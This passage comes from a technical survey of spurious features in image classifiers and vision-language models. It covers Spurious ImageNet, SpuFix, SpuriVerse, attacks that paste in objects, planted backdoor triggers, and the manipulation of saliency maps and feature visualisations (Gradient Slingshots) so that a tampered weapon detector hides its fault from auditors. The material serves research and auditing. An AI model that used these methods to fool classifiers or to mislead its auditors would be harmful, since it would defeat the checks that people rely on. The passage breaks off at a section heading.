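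For each class, the researchers made pictures for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten to which the network gave the highest probability for the class. One researcher then looked at each picture, the five training photographs with the largest contributions from that direction, and Grad-CAM heatmaps for all six. The heatmaps used the direction's contribution instead of the class logit as the score, so a map could highlight the feeder without the bird.

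The labeller marked a direction as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the picture mainly showed something that wasn't the class object;
- the five photographs consistently showed the same thing;
- the heatmaps fell mostly off the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and yielded 337 directions. A second labeller rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

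Saliency was secondary here. When every photograph shows both a bird and a feeder, a heatmap helps show which of them the direction responds to. But Neuhaus and colleagues thought the directions and the training photographs would in principle be enough to identify spurious features, and they don't report how many labels the heatmaps changed.

### Photographs of the feature alone

To test the features, the researchers ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by a direction's contribution. From the top 625 that the adversarially trained model assigned to the class, they kept those that didn't contain the class object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", whose spurious feature is graffiti.

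Many of the 77 images showed red flowers instead of hummingbird feeders. The direction responds to both because feeders have parts that imitate flowers. OpenImages has few images of feeders, so the researchers also searched the photo site Flickr for them.

An empty feeder is a slightly unfair test, because ImageNet has no feeder class and the network must choose one of its 1,000 labels. Photographs of bees on a feeder are a better test, because the network could have chosen the correct label, "bee". The "fireboat" class has a similar problem with water jets, which appear in training photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and networks label many fountains as fireboats.

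All these photographs were chosen because they worked, so they don't show how often a feature works. For three classes, the researchers also collected ten photographs each without consulting any model. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 6 of the 10 feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the 10 scenes of canals and buildings "gondola", and 7 of the 10 American flags "flagpole". This test is small, with only thirty photographs and one rather weak network, but it gives the paper's fairest estimate of the success rate.

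The larger test uses a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph shows one spurious feature without the class object, and at least two of the same four networks had given it the class label. The researchers scored other models by AUC, the chance that a model gives the class a higher probability on a random test photograph of the real object than on a random photograph of the feature alone. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

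| Model | Trained first on a larger dataset | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | No | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | No | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | No | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | No | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L, from CLIP | Yes | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
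| ViT-B | Yes | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The first row looks worse than it should, because that network's own contributions ranked the photographs and it had one of the four votes. The other models in the table had no vote, so their scores are better evidence that the features come from ImageNet's photographs rather than from one network. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, helps partly because that dataset has separate classes for things like flags and bird feeders, but AUC is still as low as 0.5 for some classes, such as "flagpole".

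A network can also have a high AUC and a high error rate, since AUC only compares probabilities. The ConvNeXt-L with extra training has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it still labels about three quarters of the photographs of handwriting as quills (71% according to the paper's text, 76% according to a caption). Every photograph of ice hockey players without a puck got the label "puck". The puck is tiny or out of sight in the training photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what one looks like.

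The directions also guided edits to existing photographs. A diffusion model redrew each photograph, using gradients to increase the chosen direction's contribution and the target class's probability while keeping the image close to the original. Adding graffiti changed the adversarially trained network's answer to "freight car", and adding a water jet changed it to "fireboat", with no train or boat in the picture. These are a few chosen examples, and the attack had full access to the network.

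### Salient ImageNet and the noise test

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for neurons that respond to spurious features. For each class, they ranked neurons by average activation multiplied by the neuron's weight for that class, and kept the top five. For each neuron, five online workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of where it fired, and copies of the photographs altered to make it fire more strongly. They voted on whether the neuron responded to the main object or to something else. Across 232 classes, they judged 160 of 1,160 neurons spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious neuron. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and used more than a million heatmaps as masks.

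The masks make it possible to disturb one feature at a time. Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs of the class that activated each neuron most, and added random noise $n$ in proportion to the heatmap $m$:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(n\odot m).$$

They added noise to regions instead of blacking them out, because networks haven't trained on images with blacked-out regions. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the duck's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, however, noise on core regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on spurious regions in the four ordinary networks they tested.

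Neuhaus and colleagues object that the noise test depends on the accuracy of the heatmaps and doesn't show whether a feature can trigger the class alone. In the hummingbird example above, removing the feeder from the second photograph lowers the hummingbird logit from 12 to 4, still above the rival's 3, so this kind of test would detect no harm. Yet the feeder alone produces a hummingbird logit of 7. Conversely, a network may need water to recognise a drake without classifying every pond as a drake.

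They also object to relying on single neurons, because a class's top neurons often respond to similar photographs, so a search limited to five can miss a less common feature. For "groom", four of the five neurons picked out very similar photographs, yet the workers labelled three of those neurons spurious and one core. On Singla and Feizi's own network, the top five neurons for "hummingbird" missed the feeder. PCA finds more varied features because its directions are at right angles to each other.

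Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. This comparison favours the newer method because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from their own findings. The extended Salient ImageNet has more spurious features in total (630 in 357 classes), but its criteria are looser.

### SpuFix

Once someone has flagged the spurious directions $S_k$ of a class, the repair is a subtraction:

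$$z_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=z_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}.$$

SpuFix removes a flagged direction's contribution when it is positive and keeps it when it is negative. In the invented example, the "hummingbird" logit for the image of bees on a feeder falls from 7 to 0, so the classifier predicts "bee", which has a logit of 3. The image of a hummingbird at the feeder is still labeled "hummingbird", with a logit of 5.

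SpuFix needs no retraining or new labels, and it also works on other networks. For each flagged direction, it searches the new network for one whose activity rises and falls with the original direction's contribution across the class's training photographs.

On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the score improved in 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop" it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the repair, the network usually gave "bookshop" a higher probability for another kind of shopfront than for a real bookshop. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell by 0.6 points, but Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of the lost correct answers unimportant, because the network had correctly answered "puck" for photographs in which no puck was visible. The score rose much less on the other models in the table, by 0.002 to 0.047, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

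The benchmark overstates how well SpuFix works, because its photographs were selected using the same contributions that SpuFix removes. The thirty photographs collected without a model avoid this problem, and on those SpuFix reduced the errors from 6 to 3 for feeders, from 8 to 4 for canals and from 7 to 0 for flags. The remaining errors may be partly due to SpuFix only lowering a feature to its average level for the class. A feeder may also raise the logit through directions that nobody flagged.

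### Absent objects in vision-language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for the same weakness in models that handle both images and text, without using saliency maps. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, come closest to the test with feeders. They asked GPT-4 which things often appear with an object, then used an object detector to find photographs with and without each of these cues, none of which contained the object itself. They asked each model, in three wordings, whether it could see the object. For "bird", a feeder misled LLaVA most.

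The table shows how often the models reported an absent object, averaged over the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. The Qwen3.5 results come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

| Model | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 18.8% | 1.9% |

These numbers are somewhat higher than a typical cue would produce, because Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest effect for each class and model. They are still far below the rates for feeders and flags. The tasks differ, though, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question can output "no" and an ImageNet classifier can't.

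Warning models about misleading cues didn't reliably reduce false reports of absent objects. On photographs from Spurious ImageNet that contained the cue but not the object, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA reported the object 9.5–12.5% of the time. Telling them to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues raised this to 15–25%. Having them describe the image first lowered it to 4–8%, but Qwen2-VL and LLaVA then missed more objects that were present.

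Averages like these are a poor measure of how often an attacker who can pick the photographs would succeed. Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,341 photographs from their search of billions of web images. Each photograph had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, and two people had agreed that the object was absent from it. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to select the photographs, wrongly reported the object in 23.3% of them. The small model PaliGemma 2 did so in 59.1%, compared with 2.7% on POPE, an older benchmark of the same kind.

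### SpuriVerse

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from a model's mistakes instead of a list of objects. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to propose a misleading feature for each error, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. It attributed 1,717 errors to such features, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

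For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. Only some of the 124 remaining cases involve an absent object. In about a third, something that often accompanies an object or activity misleads the model, such as when it mistakes a person walking with ski poles for a skier. In others, the model focuses on the most prominent thing in the picture and overlooks the one in the question.

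None of the 15 models scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would get 40.7%. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the questions were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures with the misleading feature are a better test, particularly for models that didn't help to select the cases. On these, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 51.5% and o3 50.0%, compared with 82.0% and 85.5% on random questions from the same sources. The ideal comparison would be with the matching pictures without the feature, but the researchers used those only for selection.

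Prompting GPT-4o to name possible misleading features before answering raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Training a small Qwen2.5 model on the generated pictures had a larger effect, raising its score on associations not in the training set from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest the model had been using shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. It may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is wrong throughout the training set but usually right elsewhere.

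### SPELUNKA

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examine how models such as CLIP rank images for a text query. Their method takes a collection of photographs of one concept, such as people, and has one model write captions and another extract the things that the captions mention. It then compares how often each thing $e$ appears in the highest-ranked photographs and in the whole collection:

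$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

If 30% of all photographs show a smile but 42% of the highest-ranked ones do, $\Delta$ is 0.12. With the query "person", smiling had a $\Delta$ of almost exactly 0.12 in the model AIMv2, and Asian women were over-represented by 19 percentage points. The researchers repeated the test on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction.

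Parent and colleagues prove that a biased captioning model doesn't reverse the result. If it mentions $e$ in a share $a$ of the photographs that contain it and a share $b$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(a-b)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

which has the right sign whenever $a>b$. The proof assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in the highest-ranked photographs as in the rest. That may fail if the captioning model shares the associations of the model under test.

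To measure how informative the associations are, the researchers used 16 of them to predict whether a photograph would rank in the top 5% for its query. The average AUC was 0.93. For jewellery it was 0.93 with 16 associations but only 0.56, close to chance, with the best two. A high AUC shows that the associations correlate with the ranking, but some may be legitimate parts of the concept. All the photographs also contain the concept, so a feeder would be listed only because it helps a photograph of a bird rank higher. An attacker would still have to test the feeder without the bird.

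## What a successful attack shows about the model's reasoning

If an explanation indicates that a network treats noodles as evidence for "wok", an attacker can paste noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. If the network then classifies the photograph as "wok", the result supports the explanation. The more often the attack would work even if the explanation were wrong, the weaker that support is.

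Suppose an explanation has an even chance of being right, and a pasted object changes the label half the time if the explanation is right and one time in ten if it is wrong. If a single attempt succeeds, the probability that the explanation is right rises from 50% to $0.5/(0.5+0.1)=83\%$. A researcher who tries ten objects and reports only the best one learns much less. At least one of the ten would almost certainly work if the explanation were right, but the chance of this would still be $1-0.9^{10}=65\%$ if it were wrong. A reported success then raises the probability to only 61%. Many of the published demonstrations with pasted objects involve this kind of selection.

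### Rival causes of a changed label

A pasted object can also change the label for reasons unrelated to the suspected association. The table lists a control for each main reason and one for the association itself.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The object hid the evidence for the original class | A patch of noise or plain grey in the same place | The patch lowers the original class's logit about as much |
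| The image now shows two things, and the new label is defensible | Crops of the target class, and people's labels for the pasted object | People see the target in the pasted object |
| Pasting left sharp edges or odd lighting | Unrelated objects pasted in the same way, or a real photograph of the scene | Unrelated objects cause the same error, or the real photograph doesn't |
| A texture too fine to notice did the work | Many different photographs of the same kind of object | Only a few of them work |
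| The network learned the suspected association | The object on a blank background, and other networks trained on the same photographs | The object raises the target's logit on its own, and in the other networks too |

The noise patch can mislead anyone who looks only at the final label. In this invented example, a grey patch covers the same part of the pan as the noodles.

| Photograph | "Frying pan" logit | "Wok" logit | Lead of "wok" |
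|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **6.0** | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Grey patch over part of the pan | **4.3** | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| Noodles in the same place | 4.3 | **5.0** | 0.7 |
| Noodles beside the pan | **6.0** | 5.2 | −0.8 |

The attack has to overcome a logit gap of 2.0 before the model answers "wok". Covering the pan reduces the gap by 1.5 and the noodles themselves reduce it by 1.2, so the attack needs both effects. This is why neither a grey patch over the pan nor noodles beside it changes the answer, and why the grey patch result doesn't rule out covering as a cause. Reporting the logits as well as the labels would separate the two effects.

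Defensible labels are harder to rule out automatically. SNAFUE's filter drops patches that the classifier already associates with the target. This removes pictures of the target, but it can also remove the clearest cases of a learned association, such as a patch that shows a feeder but no hummingbird. Telling the two apart requires a person or a detector that wasn't trained on the same photographs.

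A wrong background in a composite image both removes helpful evidence and adds misleading evidence. Testing the object on a blank background as a control helps separate these effects. On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 with the larger training set did worse with objects on random backgrounds than with objects on black, so the random backgrounds did more harm than just removing the right one. If black itself also causes errors, the misleading effect is larger than the measured difference.

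Using natural photographs makes a hidden texture less likely to be the cause, as with the traffic light and the bee. But a single photograph of noodles also has its own lighting, dish and fine texture. If twenty different photographs of noodles all raise the logit for "wok", and twenty photographs of rice in similar dishes don't, the noodles are probably the cause.

### Associations in the data and shared detectors

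Even a well-controlled result doesn't show why the network responds to the object. Woks often contain noodles, so a network that uses noodles as evidence for "wok" has learned something true about its training photographs. Baseballs and sharks have no such association, but the network seems to have used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and the mouth of a shark.

Casper and colleagues divide SNAFUE's findings in a similar way. They suggest that when biased data isn't the cause, the network may have failed to reach a good solution despite having the right training objective. One of their examples is a pattern of parallel lines that leads to the label "spatula".

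The two accounts predict different results in further tests:

| Test | Association from the data | Shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| Look through the target's training photographs | Many contain the object | Few or none do |
| Try other networks trained on the same photographs | Most make the same error | The error may be limited to one network |
| Paste in only part of the object, such as red stitching on white cloth | The effect weakens as the object becomes harder to recognise | The effect survives while the shared part is visible |
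| Retrain with the object equally common in both classes | The effect disappears | Little changes, because the object was already equally rare in both |

The second test is the easiest to run but the least decisive, because networks with the same design and training data could learn the same detector.

One reason for shared detectors is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this by storing features as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length one and is present in amount $a_i$, the activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$, and reading out feature $j$ gives

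$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The second term is interference from other features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that this interference stays manageable in ordinary images, where most features are absent, but an attacker can combine features that never occur together in natural data. A baseball on a photograph of a whale is arguably such a combination. The paper's example of the shortage of space is ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class logits from only 512 numbers.

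Having more directions than dimensions doesn't by itself force much overlap, though. 1,000 directions can be arranged in 512 dimensions so that the typical cosine between two of them is only about 0.03, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If the baseball and shark detectors overlap strongly, a more likely reason is that training did little to separate them, because hardly any photographs contain both.

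*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples (images altered to cause an error). It also explains why small perturbations look like noise. The attack changes many features whose only connection is that they overlap with the target feature.

### Fragile patterns as features of the data

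The associations a network learns from its data may involve patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by tiny changes. On this view, an attack with small perturbations exploits patterns the network was right to learn, given its training goal.

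Their definitions use two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.2, which an attacker can shift by 0.5. The texture helps on ordinary photographs, but after the attack its agreement is −0.3, so it supports the wrong class.

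Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are useful by slightly altering each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the image with that class and trained a new network on the altered images. Nearly all the new labels look like mistakes to a person. In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In another, they used the same wrong class for every image of a given original class, so all dogs might be labelled "frogs", for example.

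Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They also ran it with attacks built to fool one network but not four copies trained the same way from different random starting weights. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
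|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random wrong class | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, wrong class fixed by the original | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Random wrong class, attack doesn't fool the copies | not tested | 11.3% |
| Fixed wrong class, attack doesn't fool the copies | not tested | 7.8% |

The third row is the most striking, because a network that learned only the visible objects from those images would call every dog a frog and get every test photograph wrong. The network in that row scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations.

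The last two rows show that not all attacks work this way. When an attack fools one network and none of its copies, a new network learns almost nothing from the alterations. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit flaws specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such attacks, and claimed only that useful but fragile patterns are one reason networks can be fooled.

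To find out how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues measured how much an attack on one network changed the average output of the copies. They divided that change by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A value of 1 means that the copies respond as if the image had changed class, and a value near 0 means that they hardly respond. For PGD attacks on a ResNet-50, the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1 depended on how far each colour value could move:

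| Limit on the change, out of 255 | Successful attacks that barely affected the copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Very weak attacks mostly exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited patterns that retrained copies of the network had also learned. Testing on retrained copies could also help with pasted objects. An investigator would learn little about the training data from an object that changes the label in one network but not in its retrained copies.

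A test that takes less computation is to shift, rotate or recolour the attacked image slightly. Ordinary PGD images kept the target label 95.1% of the time after such changes. Images built to avoid fooling the copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

Other researchers dispute what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If that is right, the fragile patterns are closer to visible objects than the word "imperceptible" suggests.

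It follows from Ilyas and colleagues' argument that if a network relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of it can be both complete and meaningful to people. A heatmap of a dog may look tidy because the method has smoothed away part of what the network used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that readable and faithful explanations require changing how the network is trained, which is consistent with using an adversarially trained network to find the hummingbird feeder.

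Their argument also makes it harder to treat a successful attack as proof of bad reasoning. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and noodles do predict woks. People use context too, and would reasonably guess that a blurred shape at a feeder is a hummingbird. People and models differ when the context conflicts with the object. A person who can see bees on the feeder doesn't call them hummingbirds, and people did far better than the best model on Lin and colleagues' images that defy common sense. Relying on context is therefore a weakness mainly when it overrides visible evidence or leads the model to report an object that isn't there.

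### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Saliency maps can help someone choose an attack only if the maps reflect what the network learned, and some popular kinds barely do.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of saliency maps. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network has learned no real connection between images and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

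Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the random-weight test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient method but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharp pictures of the object. Those pictures hardly changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the network.

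Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. With random weights, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the map values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An attacker who uses only the brightness of such a map may be targeting features of the image rather than what the network relies on. Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of visual similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

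*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task. If each image contains one object, a map that outlines it looks right for almost any network. The paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and passed the test. A method that fails the original test can therefore still be informative when only one of several objects determines the label, which is closer to an attacker's situation.

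Recomputing the saliency map after an attack doesn't give much confirmation. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared maps from before and after attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. When the attack changed only a few pixels, the saliency moved towards or away from those pixels, and when PGD changed the whole image slightly, the saliency spread out. They took this as evidence that attacks divert the network's attention. But they judged example images by eye and used guided backpropagation for the pixel-level maps. A map that moves towards an altered region also doesn't show which of the rival causes was responsible.

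### Cues that nobody suspected

A saliency map can depend on the network and still fail to reveal a spurious feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on false cues, so they knew in advance which cue a map should reveal. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. The cues were a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each present in only one class. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue changed more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

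The table shows how closely four kinds of map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers treat 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Map | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
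| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag better in the normal network than in the one that relied on the tag. An attacker who saw a bright tag on such a map would have no good reason to think that adding the tag would work. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

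Finding an unsuspected cue is harder still, because the person may have no image that contains it. On images without the tag, the gradient maps of the two bone-age networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But someone with only one network can't make that comparison, and even with both networks, the difference wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

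The researchers also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. For classifiers that relied on a false cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people had been told about possible cues. The median was 2 only when people had been told about possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies.

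*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may be effective. It proposes a score for how well an explanation can reveal unknown cues, based on comparing explanations from networks with and without those cues. The two findings can both be true, because measuring a difference between two networks' explanations is easier than having a person name the cue from one network's maps.

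False alarms are less of a problem for an attacker than for an auditor, because an attacker can test a suspected cue on a few photographs and drop it if it has no effect. Missed cues are the more serious limit, because nobody tests an object that no map has highlighted.

### The planted-trigger benchmark

Casper and colleagues compared a wider range of tools in their 2023 benchmark, again using triggers they had planted themselves so that the right answer was known. They planted 12 in a ResNet-50 by relabelling about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch or style trigger and 1 in 1,500 for each natural object. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that leads to the label "bullfrog", four were visual styles, such as the texture of jelly beans, and four were natural objects, such as a fork that leads to "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of test images and the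 natural objects on 31–43%. The researchers blurred the edges of the patches during training so that the network wouldn't learn to respond to sharp edges instead.

Sixteen saliency tools were tested on an easy version of the problem. Each tool was run on 100 photographs that already contained a patch trigger, and its score was the correlation between its map and the patch's true position. The test used the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, with the same patches. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The gradient map and four tools that alter parts of the input were modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest often fell short of it.

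Occlusion has an advantage here because it tests the cause directly. If covering the smiley face restores the right answer, the face was responsible. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion does poorly with very small features, large features and groups of features. It was still the most reliable tool in this test, and many black-box attackers can use it.

Feature-synthesis tools had a harder task because they had to produce pictures of the trigger without any image that contained it. Casper and colleagues showed pictures from nine tools to 1,000 people, divided into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, people chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

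The best individual tools were SNAFUE, two kinds of generated patch, and one way of visualising the target class's output neuron, but people were still right less than half the time with any of them. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output neuron, possibly because a trigger activates a pattern of many neurons, each of which also responds to other things. No tool reliably revealed a style trigger. People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine tools, but not by a statistically significant margin.

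These scores don't directly show which family is better, because one measures location in a given image and the other measures recognition of an unseen object. Casper and colleagues say that the synthesis tools achieve more while having less to work from. Recognition is clearly the relevant task for an attacker looking for an object to paste in. Planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so real weaknesses are probably harder to find.

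### Tests of faithfulness in 2026

Researchers now often report a deletion test with a new saliency method. They remove pixels in the map's order of importance and record how fast the class's probability falls. An insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, runs both tests on transformers and averages the results over three ways of removing a pixel, replacing it with black, the average colour or a blurred version of the image.

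*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports encouraging results for Grad-CAM from a small test on 200 images of hand signs. During deletion, the average probability was 0.081 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 in random order. During insertion, it was 0.888 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.605 in random order. Random order is a weak control, however, because anyone can guess that the hand matters. Comparing Grad-CAM with a simple outline of the hand would show whether it adds anything to that guess.

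The details of the test also affect the outcome. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast scans, lists the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the true one. Filling every gap with the same fixed value can distort the results, because the altered images are unlike any the network was trained on. The paper also cites an older benchmark that removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network, in which several methods did little better than a random ranking.

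Deletion tests give an attacker good evidence about what to cover, and insertion tests give good evidence about which parts of the existing image are enough to support the class. Neither test adds content from outside the original image, so a saliency map could score well on both and still not help the attacker choose what to paste.

### Explanations that someone has manipulated

An explanation can also mislead because someone has tampered with it. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, changed saliency maps while leaving the classifier's answer almost unaffected. Their method needs the model's predictions and explanations but not its weights:

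1. Find the second most likely class for the original image.
2. Take the image that the model most confidently assigns to that class, and compute its saliency map.
3. Keep only the pixel values with the highest positive scores.
4. Blend them faintly into the original image at the same positions.

The results differ sharply between the two networks. The table shows how much the maps changed, relative to the original map's total, when the blend used the top 10% of values at a strength of 6%. The maps come from DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares the image with a set of reference images. The control added random noise.

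| Network | Change in map, *EXIAA* | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, *EXIAA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4 points |
| ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3 points |

On the transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it was barely better than noise, and with only the top 1% of values it was worse. Pesce and colleagues describe their method as significantly better than the control, but the more worrying finding for ResNet-18 is that noise alone changes half the map. A changed map may still be correct, since the image now contains traces of another class.

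Someone who controls the network can go further and fake a feature visualisation. The method of Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, relies on the fact that feature visualisation usually starts from noise and follows the gradient. The images along that route look nothing like photographs, so a network can behave differently there without affecting its ordinary answers. Bareeva and colleagues retrained networks so that, along the route, the chosen feature has the value

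$$f(q)=C-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q_t-q\|^2,$$

where $q$ is the current image, $q_t$ is a picture of their choice, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The gradient of this function is $\gamma(q_t-q)$, which always points towards the chosen picture. A second part of the training keeps the network's activations on real photographs close to their original values.

In one test, Bareeva and colleagues manipulated a ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" neuron resembled a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, while the network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.1%. In another, they manipulated a weapon detector that had been trained to treat assault rifles as harmless, so that the visualisation of its rifle feature showed a penguin. The feature still distinguished rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector still let all the rifles through. An attacker who relied on the visualisation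 alone would not learn that a rifle is a very effective object to add to an image, and an auditor who did the same would miss the fault.

Real photographs exposed the manipulation in both cases. The photographs that activated the rifle feature most still showed rifles, with no penguins among the top 100. A photograph of a Dalmatian activated the spider neuron most, but no other Dalmatian appeared in the top 100. This check depends on having suitable photographs, so a collection without rifles wouldn't reveal that a feature responds to them.

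## Using explanations to detect and prevent these attacks

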